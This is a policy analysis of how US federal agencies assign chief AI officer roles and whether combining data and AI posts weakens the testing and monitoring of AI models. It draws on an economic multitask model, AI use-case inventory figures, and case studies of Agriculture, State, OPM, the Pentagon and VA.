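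In the 2025 survey run by the council of federal chief data officers, 29 of roughly 100 agencies responded, according to Adams and Hall in *2025 CDO Council Survey Results*. When asked how the council could help with AI, one respondent wrote, "Share information on successful monitoring of bias and drift". One answer proves little about the other agencies, but it suggests that this data chief saw drift as part of the job and lacked expertise rather than focus.

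### Why effort may move to the task that others can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 economics paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, offers a general explanation of how one task can crowd out another. In the model, an employer wants several things from one worker but cannot see how much effort the worker puts into each task. The employer sees only imperfect measures of results, and pays more when they improve. Rewarding a measure that depends mostly on luck makes the worker's pay riskier. Because the worker dislikes risk, the employer does better to attach little or no reward to such a measure, and to give no direct reward for a task that has no usable measure.

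If two tasks compete for the same attention and only one can be measured, any reward for that one draws effort away from the other. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat salary, even when one task is easy to measure.

A small example, which leaves out luck and risk, illustrates the effect. Suppose a data chief who is also AI chief spends *d* hours a week on cataloging data and *m* hours on monitoring models. The official cares equally about both tasks and gets 30 units of satisfaction from each hour of either. Long hours are tiring, and an hour on one task is more tiring when the official has already spent many on the other. Superiors can count catalog entries, so they add a reward of *s* units, in praise or in a met deadline, for each hour of cataloging. The official then chooses the hours that maximize

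(30 + *s*) × *d* + 30 × *m* − ½ × (*d*² + *m*² + *d* × *m*).

The final product, *d* × *m*, makes the tasks compete. Suppose also that an hour of cataloging is worth 1 to the agency and an hour of monitoring is worth 3.

| Reward per hour of cataloging (*s*) | Hours on cataloging | Hours on monitoring | Total hours | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
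| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With a reward of 15, the official works ten more hours each week and doubles the time spent on the catalog, but monitoring falls by half. This leaves the agency worse off, although anyone who looked only at the catalog would think the arrangement a success. The official cares about models throughout and has the time and skill to monitor them.

The result depends on several assumptions, and each could fail in a real agency.

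The tasks may not compete, since if one team catalogs data and another monitors models, pressure on the first need not affect the second. In the example, removing the *d* × *m* term leaves monitoring at 30 hours whatever the reward for cataloging. The best case for combining the posts is that the tasks may even help each other, because someone who has just traced where a model's inputs come from can check them for drift more quickly.

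Whether the agency loses also depends on how much the neglected task is worth. With these numbers, it loses only if an hour of monitoring is worth more than twice an hour of cataloging. That probably isn't true for a model that sorts internal mail, so the official would be right to work on the catalog.

Oversight of model risk, the neglected task, might be measurable. OMB could ask each agency how often its fraud model flags honest claimants, and superiors could then reward a lower error rate as easily as a longer data catalog. The measure would be hard to interpret, though, because the error rate might fall due to better oversight or just an easier batch of claims.

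Finally, the reward has to be strong enough to change behavior. Federal officials mostly earn a salary that does not vary with catalog entries, which is close to the flat pay that Holmström and Milgrom recommend for such cases. Their pressure comes instead from deadlines, reports to Congress and the risk of embarrassment. No one has measured how strongly these incentives affect AI chiefs.

The survey fits the model moderately well. Public engagement is hard to measure, and it was among the first things data chiefs cut. But Wang and colleagues' interviews suggest that the measurable task need not be a data task. They warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies focus on following rules at the expense of real leadership. An AI chief with no other job still has to file an AI inventory and publish a compliance plan, so taking away the data post would remove only one source of distraction.

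Holmström and Milgrom also advised putting easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak rewards. Taken literally, this favors giving the data catalog and model monitoring to different officials. It would equally favor keeping model monitoring separate from the job of an information chief whose superiors track system outages and security breaches. The advice also assumes that an agency can find two people who are equally good at either job, which small agencies often cannot do.

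### Turnover and acting chiefs

Frequent changes of chief make it harder to combine the two posts. A new chief has to learn which models the agency runs and which warnings the last chief left unresolved, and this will take longer for an official with another full-time job. Of the 18 people on the October roster, seven were acting AI chiefs, including three of the six who also ran data. An acting chief can do the job well, but probably has less standing to stop a program that a permanent senior colleague wants.

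Several of the early chiefs left quickly. *Departure of GM's AI Chief Could Portend More*, an article mainly about companies, lists three who left in the first four months of 2025, from the Justice Department, Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. The cybersecurity agency's chief had served six months, and the Justice Department's less than a year. The Justice official was the only AI chief Wang and colleagues found who had come straight from outside government. A change of administration explains some of this turnover, and there is no sign that second posts caused it.

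Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former AI chiefs and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. An official who came from data management and expects to return to it may benefit more from a reputation for good data work than from one for careful model testing, which would add a personal reason to favor data. But the finding is weak evidence for any such bias, because it is also consistent with AI specialists continuing to work in AI.

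### What agencies disclosed about their riskiest AI

The government's consolidated inventory gives some idea of how much AI these officials oversee. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, not counting the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Part of the growth came from a change in reporting at NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to include research projects. Even without NASA, the government would have added about 1,000 uses, in a year when many data offices lost staff.

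Agencies labeled 12% of the uses high-impact, down from about 16% under the broadly similar categories of 2024. They also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that officials decided were not, about one for every four that kept the label. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these decisions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some agencies removed the label around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices. Those changes may have been honest corrections, but they also released the uses from the requirements just as the requirements took effect.

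AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's file, breaks down the answers for the 445 uses that agencies did label high-impact:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
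| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 of the 445 uses, or 9%. Some of the rest may also be monitored, since a blank entry does not mean that monitoring was absent, and others may have had nothing to monitor because they were still in development or already retired. Agencies also compiled most of these answers before the April deadline. The number of blanks is almost identical for all eight safeguards, which suggests that some agencies skipped the whole set of questions rather than just the awkward ones. The register's introduction says that seven in ten agencies gave no answer, but the table counts systems, so one department with many systems could account for many of the blanks.

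Agencies answered the question about monitoring for 127 uses. They had established monitoring for 40 of these (31%) and were still working on it for the rest. Testing before deployment was slightly further along, at 35%. So even where agencies answered, most of the work on model risk was unfinished a few months before they had to complete it or shut the systems down.

We can learn little about data chiefs from these totals, because data chiefs oversee very few of the high-impact systems. Veterans Affairs, Justice, Homeland Security and Energy account for 413 of the 445 high-impact uses, and none of them has a joint data and AI chief on the October roster. Agriculture, State and NASA do have joint chiefs, and together they reported eight high-impact uses. Their missions may involve less high-impact AI, or their officials may be slower to apply the label. Such slowness would not be unique to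 data offices, since Health and Human Services, where the information chief runs AI, reported 447 uses and called two of them high-impact.

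## Agriculture, State and the personnel office: one official for data and AI

The Agriculture Department and the State Department each have one official responsible for both data and AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had one too, Taka Ariga, but by September 2025 the acting chief information officer held its AI post. All three agencies have published plans for managing their data and models. At Agriculture, an inspector general has also checked some of the promises in its plans.

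### The case for merging the posts

Nick Hart argues for a joint post on the grounds that data quality and data governance determine whether AI works at all, so whoever decides on AI should understand them. Suppose an agency wants to train a fraud model on ten years of benefit claims, but it changed the claim form in the sixth year. A data chief would probably know this and could insist on using only the later claims. An AI specialist new to the agency might learn of the change only after the model had failed. Hart also told GovCIO Media & Research that a joint post has advantages, especially for smaller agencies.

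Ariga made a similar case from experience. Besides the AI and data posts, he was OPM's director of enterprise data and AI, and he said the arrangement was deliberate. He argued that combined posts speed up decisions, clarify who is accountable and keep data and AI work coordinated, which matters most when the technology and its risks are both changing fast. Faster decisions could also help with safety, since an official who controls the data can cut off a faulty model's inputs without first persuading a colleague.

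But Ariga warned that without clear authority and support, combined posts can turn into "bureaucratic Jenga", with titles that exist more for show than for results. Constantly handling urgent problems can leave the official little time for strategy. Hart worries that agencies are merging these jobs faster than the policy framework can catch up. Neither opposes joint posts, but both think they need real backing.

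Hart's argument is strongest for faults that begin in the data and weakest for misuse. The speed Ariga values applies to bad decisions as well as good ones.

### Reporting lines and staff

Christopher Alvares, who once ran a data analytics team serving biotechnology and drug companies, has been Agriculture's AI chief since 2023. The joint data and AI post is in the office of the chief information officer, a role Sam Berry left in September 2026, as Will reported in *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization* (2026).

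In *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Alvares describes a network of assistant chief data officers in the department's main divisions who also serve as assistant AI chiefs. Agriculture has therefore merged data and AI roles at two levels. The assistants catalog AI uses, help judge whether each one meets OMB's minimum practices, and act as "the first line of defense for AI governance". Much of the other help Alvares mentions is junior. The department had eight early-career technology fellows in fiscal year 2025, shared among data, AI and security work, and Alvares has brought in more than 30 interns since fiscal year 2024.

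Amy Ritualo, previously deputy data chief at State, became acting chief data and AI officer in January 2025 and was still acting in October 2026. Ritualo is also the department's statistical official. The chief data and AI officer runs the Center for Analytics, which builds data and AI tools. Ritualo's predecessor, Matthew Graviss, wrote in *Department of State Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) that the center belonged to a management office and worked on behalf of the under secretary for management. It has since moved into the technology bureau, according to the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). By September 2024, 15 chief data officers had joined State's bureaus to lead data and AI work there.

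An archived State description of the AI post, which GovCIO Media & Research quotes, makes its holder responsible for "making data accessible, interoperable and actionable". That describes a data job, but it is only one line, and its writer may have had the data half of the title in mind.

It is unclear who runs AI at OPM. Perryn Ashmore, the acting chief information officer, signed the agency's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) as acting chief AI officer. The October 2026 roster still lists Ashmore, with a note that Ashmore's LinkedIn profile gives a different job, in staff training. MeriTalk reports that under hiring guidance OPM issued in August 2026, an agency that decides a hiring tool is not high-impact must document the decision to its chief AI officer. At OPM itself, it may be unclear who would receive that document.

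### Promises about data and about models

Agriculture's promises come from Alvares's plan and USDA's *AI Strategy* (2025). OPM's come from Ashmore's plan and its companion, *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). State made its promises in 2024, when Graviss was in charge and the earlier OMB rules applied.

| | Agriculture | State | OPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | "improving data quality, access, and stewardship" | "facilitating data quality assurance" | Assessments of "quality, origin, and potential bias" |
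| Data access | In-house data platform; standard sharing processes | "brokering appropriate access to AI-ready data" | Standard sharing agreements, in development |
| AI inventory | Call for updates twice a year | AI chief "validates and verifies each entry" yearly | Board reviews it quarterly; dashboard flags unregistered systems |
| Testing before use | Volunteers try to defeat the guardrails; outside testing contract under consideration | Independent test team | Review at each stage; independent evaluation of high-impact systems |
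| Monitoring | Automated rules for generative AI in the cloud | Test team monitors performance; owners certify compliance yearly | Continuous monitoring tools and audit logs |
| Response to failures | "Develop feedback mechanisms" | Users report problems through each application | Board works to "identify root causes and prevent recurrence" |
| Shutdown | AI and security chiefs work together if it becomes necessary | Owner must shut down a use that the AI chief or steering committee finds non-compliant | Board may suspend the authorization and revoke access |

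The agencies made similar promises about data but differed more on models. State arguably made the firmest promises about models, although its AI chief also ran data. Anyone who wanted to use AI that might affect rights or safety would need the chief's approval. After a shutdown, the owner could restart the system only if the Center for Analytics had approved a compliance plan. Graviss also planned to require updates, including independent reviews, whenever the system or its context changed significantly. That would catch some drift and misuse if owners reported the changes.

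Agriculture's promises were weaker, particularly on evidence. Until the department hires a firm to test its AI products, Alvares relies on "evidence and testimonials from AI product leads," who have an obvious interest in the outcome, to decide whether the products meet the minimum practices. The volunteer testers are a better check, and Alvares reports that they found major problems that traditional testing had overlooked. But they look for ways around a product's guardrails before release, so they would not discover that a fraud model catches less fraud each year.

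OPM, where an information chief holds the AI post, has the tidiest process. Every system needs an impact assessment and a model card, which is normally a short account of what a model is for and how well it works. Projects then pass through fixed stages from sandbox to retirement. But the technical safeguards Ashmore lists in the compliance plan are access controls, audit logging and encryption, which help keep intruders out but don't stop a model from misclassifying a job. This is roughly the gap one would expect from an information chief. Ashmore also has the governance board decide on waivers, which is hard to reconcile with OMB's rule that the AI chief may not delegate that power.

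None of the three compliance plans sets a deadline for telling the AI chief that a model has failed.

### What inspectors found at Agriculture

Few systems at these agencies carry the high-impact label. AI Analytics counts 4 of 162 reported uses at Agriculture and 3 of 60 at State, and its government-wide total means OPM has at most one. The published totals for testing and monitoring do not list State's three separately. Agriculture's Office of Inspector General reported in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that the department had not put the minimum practices in place by the April 2026 deadline.

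Agriculture had met four of the seven OMB requirements that the inspectors checked. It had named an AI chief and published a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a generative AI policy or adopted the minimum practices. Anyone outside the department can confirm the four it met, while the other three concern how its own staff handle AI.

The department also fell short of Alvares's plan, which said that the AI chief reviews every use in the inventory to see whether it is high-impact. The inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might qualify, asked for the supporting documents, and found that the information chief's office "had not performed or documented its reviews as required". The department was asking for inventory updates once a year rather than twice. The inspectors also could not confirm that the list was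 complete, because the department relied on staff to report their own systems.

The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 AI uses in operation had started without the required security authorization. That is a serious security lapse, but the inspectors did not measure whether any model was accurate.

Some of this evidence fits a focus on data. In fiscal year 2025, Agriculture finished moving its data platform in-house, while the contract for outside testing of AI products was still under discussion and remained so in March 2026. The unreliable AI inventory is harder to explain this way, because a data office should be good at inventories. That problem is also not unique to joint posts, since GAO once told 15 agencies to fix their AI inventories.

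The inspectors explained that the department had "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". A chief AI officer with no data post could easily have made the same choice, because OMB asks every chief AI officer to promote AI. The inspectors did not blame the joint post and addressed their recommendations to the chief information officer's office as a whole.

That office agreed to all four recommendations, with completion dates between June and December 2026. The most useful change may be a checklist for technology purchases, which the AI chief or a delegate must approve or reject. It gives the chief a veto that OMB does not require, but it also adds work for an official who already has two jobs.

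### Why an Agriculture official called human review "untenable"

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable in our industry or in government" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). He said the agency no longer had the staff or contract support for it, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back.

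The department tells the public something different. On its website, USDA describes human judgment and oversight as essential to all its AI activities. In its strategy, it promises a human in the loop for AI that looks for inaccurate information in loan applications, and summarizes the division of labor as "AI spots fraud, humans decide the action."

Rojas said AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework, has analyzed its networks and has walled off its sensitive systems, as he said Agriculture has. He also called for national rules on AI.

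The remark is better evidence of a staffing shortage than of a focus on data. Rojas gave the shortage as the reason, and Alvares had written a year earlier that limited AI funding in "an austere budget environment" increased the risk of improper deployments. Rojas works in security, does not speak for the data office and, in the remarks that Will quotes, did not mention data quality. He proposed mostly network security in place of human review. Continuous network monitoring might show that an agent had opened a file it had no reason to open, but it would be much less likely to show that the agent had wrongly marked an honest farmer's loan application as suspicious.

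Still, a shortage may not be the whole explanation. Rojas spoke of "our industry" as well as government, and federal cuts would not explain a problem in private companies. Someone who believes AI tools can check their own work might drop human reviewers even with a full budget. It would help to know how many reviewers Agriculture had before the cuts, and whether it would rehire them if it could.

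### How State tested its chatbot

State has a stricter rule than the one Rojas called untenable. Under Graviss's plan, a human must review every output of generative AI for accuracy and appropriateness, whatever its audience. The rule adds little work for StateChat, the department's internal chatbot, because the employee who asked the question can read the answer, but busy employees may not check it carefully.

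StateChat is also the best evidence that a joint data and AI office can take model risk seriously. The Center for Analytics built it and first gave it to about 150 testers, including security and AI specialists. According to the State Department's playbook, independent testers examined ten categories of risk before launch, and other checks covered misinformation and accuracy in context. The center then expanded access to 8,000 people over five months. Getting security approval for sensitive material took about a year.

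The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects, paid for infrastructure and specialist hiring at State. Agriculture's chief also oversees both data and AI but describes having far fewer resources, so money probably accounts for some of the difference in testing between the two departments. State may also test its less visible systems less thoroughly than StateChat, its showpiece.

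There is also a conflict of interest, because Ritualo leads the center that built StateChat, oversees the department's AI and co-sponsored the playbook that describes the project as a model for other agencies. Independent testers reduce the conflict, but Graviss's plan leaves open whom they report to. The Technology Modernization Fund credits the chatbot with 62,000 users, 98% adoption and two hours saved per person each week. Those figures measure use and time saved, and a chatbot could do well on both while occasionally inventing sources.

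The chatbot's uses have also spread. The Reuters article *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that StateChat would help pick the foreign service officers who sit on promotion panels. The department announced this use in a cable, so it was approved. But tests of security and general accuracy are weak evidence that a chatbot chooses panels fairly, so an official who oversees AI should want a separate test for that purpose.

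AI agents will make the human review rule harder to follow. In its combined data and AI strategy of September 2025, State foresees autonomous systems for administrative work, emergency responses and oversight of foreign aid, according to ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov also reports that the department wants to streamline risk management for secure experiments. In April 2026 Ritualo described State's work on agents as exploratory and focused on guardrails, FedScoop reported. Employees are also building their own tools, with more than 120 projects on the department's AI platform. FedScoop noted that State's 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any agents. If some of these projects become agents, nobody may be reading each output, and State will need more reviewers or a different rule.

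### OPM before and after the split

OPM moved the AI post from its data chief to its information chief, but we can learn little from comparing the agency before and after the move, because the amount of AI it used also changed. GAO counted only four AI uses reported by OPM for 2023 and two for 2024. By September 2025, OPM had given generative AI assistants to all its knowledge workers and was using AI to sort job descriptions. The later documents are fuller, but Ashmore had far more AI to write about and a new OMB memorandum to answer.

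One OPM project illustrates what an agency might lose by separating the posts. In April 2025 OPM announced that it would use AI to check the accuracy of federal employees' personnel records, MeriTalk reported. If the model flagged a correct hiring date as an error and a clerk changed it, the mistake would enter the agency's data and could affect someone's pension years later. An AI chief who looked only at the model's overall error rate might miss the problem, while a data chief might notice that hiring dates no longer matched payroll. Hart's argument works well here because the model's error is also an error in the data.

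## The Pentagon's combined data and AI office

Wang and colleagues found that the Defense Department requested $435 million for its joint data and AI office for fiscal year 2025. That was far more than other agencies requested for their AI chiefs, though much of it was presumably for platforms and software rather than oversight. Still, if Agriculture relied on volunteer testers because it lacked money and specialists, the Pentagon's office should have done better.

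The comparison with civilian agencies is loose. OMB's rules exempt AI in national security systems, and the government's consolidated inventory leaves the department out, so the public cannot see how many of the Pentagon's riskiest AI systems anyone tests or monitors. The public evidence is mostly about charters, job titles and data systems. (Some of it carries the name Department of War, a secondary title that the department has used since September 2025.)

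### Four offices become one

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in December 2021, and it was fully operating by 1 June 2022, as Defense News (2022) reported. Hicks built it from four existing bodies:

- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year and worked on tasks such as predicting when equipment would need repair.
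- The chief data officer and a supporting staff were responsible for common data sets that the whole department could use.
- Advana, a data platform from the comptroller's office, drew on 437 source systems by June 2024, including financial, logistics and health care records.
- The Defense Digital Service supplied software specialists.

At first Hicks merged the staffs but not the top jobs, because a 2019 law required the data chief to report through the chief information officer. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks moved the data chief's staff to the new office, left the data chief's reporting line unchanged and asked for a draft bill to change it. By November 2024 the office's head was both chief data officer and chief AI officer, as set out in its charter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive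 5105.89* (2024).

Unlike the statute on data chiefs, the charter also gives that official a duty to deal with models. Two of the charter's 41 items cover AI assurance policy and methods for testing AI. Many of the others concern expanding the use of data and AI, and the first item makes the official responsible for "accelerating the adoption" of both.

### Where the testers sat

The office led the department's policy on responsible AI and AI assurance from the start. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) required it to work on both areas with the under secretary for research and engineering and the director of operational test and evaluation, whose separate office judges whether new weapons work.

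Jane Pinelis ran the AI Assurance Directorate in 2022. GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* reported that she wanted the directorate to provide arguments and evidence that AI systems meet the military's requirements and perform adequately where troops will use them. This is close to the model validation bank regulators want and has little to do with cataloging data.

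But in its fact sheet *Productizing Expertise to Empower RAI Novices* (2022), the CDAO described skills in testing and ethics as "in high demand and short supply". It planned to give ordinary program staff tools and guidance for drafting their own evaluation plans, so that experts could spend their time reviewing the drafts. This seems a sensible response to the shortage, provided the experts do review the drafts and program managers have to heed their comments.

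The office's best-known product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, helps project teams check their work against the department's ethical principles, which include reliability and traceability. The office called the process voluntary, so a team that expected bad results could presumably skip it.

According to David Jin's official biography, he later led the office's AI Assessment and Assurance division and developed tools for testing and continuously monitoring AI, as well as the department's method for evaluating large language models. Monitoring could catch drift, and the evaluations could catch some misbehavior, but the biography does not give the number of systems tested or the faults found.

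An organization chart dated 13 February (CDAO, 2025) puts assurance under a deputy for acquisition and assurance, and apparently puts responsible AI under the deputy for policy. The testers therefore did not report to the people who ran the data platforms, but they shared a superior with the people who bought AI. This arrangement could help if it led to contracts that required vendors to allow testing, but a deputy who has spent months arranging a purchase may not welcome a bad test result.

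### Under the research and engineering chief

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

| Date | Body | Direct superior |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Chief information officer |
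| February 2022 | Chief Digital and AI Office | Deputy secretary |
| November 2024 | Same | Secretary under the charter; deputy secretary according to the Congressional Research Service |
| August 2025 | Same | Under secretary for research and engineering |

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that uniting the department's innovation bodies under its technology chief had let the office work much faster.

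Both were talking about how hard and fast the department would push AI. The effect on testing got less attention but may be important. Under the 2022 memorandum, Michael's office was an outside partner on assurance policy. Now Michael is the AI chief's superior and also runs the Defense Innovation Unit and other bodies whose job is to get new technology to troops. If the AI chief wanted to hold back a faulty model, the objection would go first to someone with strong reasons to deploy the model. But an under secretary who understands the technology might take the objection more seriously than a deputy secretary with the whole department to run.

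DefenseScoop (2025) described an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical employees from the office that year. An official told MeriTalk that the office was eliminating its chief technology officer's directorate to be more efficient. Douglas Matty, the office's head, left in December 2025. Mapes filled in until Cameron Stanley took over. Stanley had been a data chief in the Pentagon's intelligence staff and had led Project Maven, an early effort to put AI into military use, so the office had a leader with experience in both data and AI.

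### What became of testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since named test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department is "blowing up", according to an article on the website of the Air Force's Air University. A "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office can waive requirements that are not in statute, presumably including much of the AI office's own guidance on testing. A team whose purpose is to remove barriers is poorly placed to judge which tests are worth the delay, though Hegseth has a point that delay is also a risk, since troops go without useful tools while they wait.

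By September 2026 the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people. None had a title that mentioned assurance, testing or responsible AI, and the deputy for acquisition and assurance was no longer listed. Jin had moved from assurance to leading the rollout of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI portal, and then become acting deputy for enterprise AI. By the end of August the portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

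The office's chief tester designed the department's evaluations of language models and may well run a safer rollout than a manager who had never tested one. Another deputy, Davey Gibian, wrote a book on how attackers can fool machine learning systems. In July the CDAO website still had pages on AI assurance, responsible AI and testing, although web pages often stay up after the teams they describe are gone. The office may have a capable assurance team one level below the people on the list.

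Since then the public has been able to see even less. In November, Vincent found that the renamed Super Intelligence Office's website listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source said several other senior posts were empty, and Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the current structure. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was a real risk of AI "being misused or misapplied".

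The office seems to have taken model risk seriously from 2022 until at least early 2025, so a joint data and AI office can do so when it has money and dedicated testers. It is much less clear that this continued after the leadership changed. Testing lost its senior post, which is a bad sign, but nobody has published how many testers the office had before and after the change, or how many systems they examined.

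Data work does not appear to have crowded out the testers, whatever happened to them. The pressure came from leaders who wanted to put AI into use quickly, and an AI office without data duties would have faced the same pressure under the same under secretary.

The separate operational test office has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. GAO audited its coverage of fast-track weapons programs between January and June 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February. These programs are not limited to AI, but the figures suggest that the test office has little spare capacity if the AI office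 does less testing.

### What inspectors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covered the office's strategy and policy. Between January 2023 and June 2024, inspectors interviewed officials from four parts of the department and read policies, drafts and correspondence. The office's charter was due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. The office's four predecessors still officially owned more than 60 directives and other governing documents. The office also disagreed with the chief information officer about what counted as "digital infrastructure". Hicks's charter took effect four days after the report was published.

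The inspectors had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI, which would have revealed more about model risk, but they dropped that part to concentrate on policy. In June 2026 they opened a follow-up on the recommendations from this and other reviews, including a classified February 2026 evaluation of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

GAO's published findings are also mainly about management. GAO wanted the department to review its AI strategy regularly, and was satisfied when the office set up an annual review in March 2024. GAO also found, according to FEDweek, that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce. Without someone in that role, the department would have trouble knowing how many of its people can test a model.

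The most detailed public evidence concerns data. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), inspectors worked from July 2024 to November 2025 and tested 20 controls on the flow of non-financial data into Advana. They judged 15 effective and five ineffective. Ten of the 15 passes were for having policies and procedures in place. The failures were more practical:

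- 78 of 387 source systems had no agreement setting out who was responsible for what.
- 26 of 29 users with special privileges had access forms that did not support those privileges.
- The office did not run its own checks that incoming data were accurate and complete.
- It did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer went wrong.

Officials blamed staff shortages and turnover for some of this. They also argued that the rules did not suit a system as large as Advana, and that the owners of the source systems were responsible for checking the data. Ten of the 12 recommendations were unresolved when the inspectors published the audit in May 2026.

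The audit has limits. The inspectors did not check whether the data were right. In the three systems they studied closely, users had built their own checks, and senior leaders' staff could name few cases where those leaders routinely relied on the non-financial data. But the weaknesses could still make a model less reliable. If a squadron's maintenance system started recording flight time in minutes instead of hours and no one checked the incoming values, a model that predicts engine repairs could begin to fail, and the people who run it might look for the fault in the wrong place.

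At the Pentagon, basic controls on data were weak as well, in an office headed by the chief data officer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a joint office looks after data and neglects models. A shortage of staff explains part of the weakness. The rest seems to come from a preference for easy access, since the office told the inspectors it wanted to get as close as possible to a policy of "any authorized user for any authorized purpose".

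Financial data got better treatment. The office had validation checks for financial systems, and the Department of War announced in 2026 that an independent examination had found the platform's controls over financial reporting effective. Outside accountants audit those systems every year, whereas nobody had audited Advana's controls on other data in the previous five years. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which effort goes to the work that someone measures. The department is also under heavy pressure to get its first clean audit, so financial data may matter more to its leaders. But if regular outside checks made the difference, yearly outside tests of a few models might protect testing better than another change in the reporting line. Such tests would be easier to arrange for a model that forecasts repairs than for a classified targeting aid.

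## Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security: AI chiefs from technology offices

Agriculture, State, the personnel office and the Pentagon have all put one person in charge of both data and AI, at least for a time. But Veterans Affairs (VA) and Homeland Security (DHS) gave the AI post to people who ran their technology offices. If models at VA and DHS also went untested or unmonitored, a focus on data can't explain that, and it becomes a less convincing explanation at the other agencies.

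Both departments have a lot of risky AI to oversee. VA reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses among those active at DHS in January 2026.

### An AI team under the technology chief

Charles Worthington was VA's chief technology officer and chief AI officer at the same time. By March 2026, Kimberly McManus, a deputy technology chief, had become acting AI chief. She was still acting AI chief in October, when GovCIO Media & Research described her deputy role as an earlier job, so she may no longer hold both positions.

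In February 2026, VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, was also doing the chief information officer's job, according to the address line of *VHA Facilities’ Collection and Oversight of Specialty Care Call Data* (2026), from VA's Office of Inspector General. Deputy secretaries chair the AI boards of large agencies, so Lawrence would have led both the office that supplied VA's AI tools and the board that oversees them. This arrangement gives an AI chief more direct access to senior leadership, but it leaves fewer senior people with a reason to object.

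The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, has its own National AI Institute, with a staff of three. In 2025 the institute and the AI chief's team coordinated health AI informally, and other VHA staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval from either.

Lack of expertise doesn't seem to be the main problem. McManus co-wrote a VA position paper on large language models in May 2023, and the inspectors credited both small teams with dedication and expertise.

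### Chat tools in patient care

In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of "a potential patient safety risk" from AI chat tools. The inspectors had started work in October, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and published this early memorandum because they considered the issue critical. Their full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, messages and meeting minutes. They did not test the tools or report any cases of patient harm.

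The tools are VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Neither is designed for clinical work, but VA allows staff to use both with patient information. MeriTalk reported that VA GPT alone has more than 95,000 users. VA cannot measure how many of them use it for patient care. The best indication comes from an app where staff share prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

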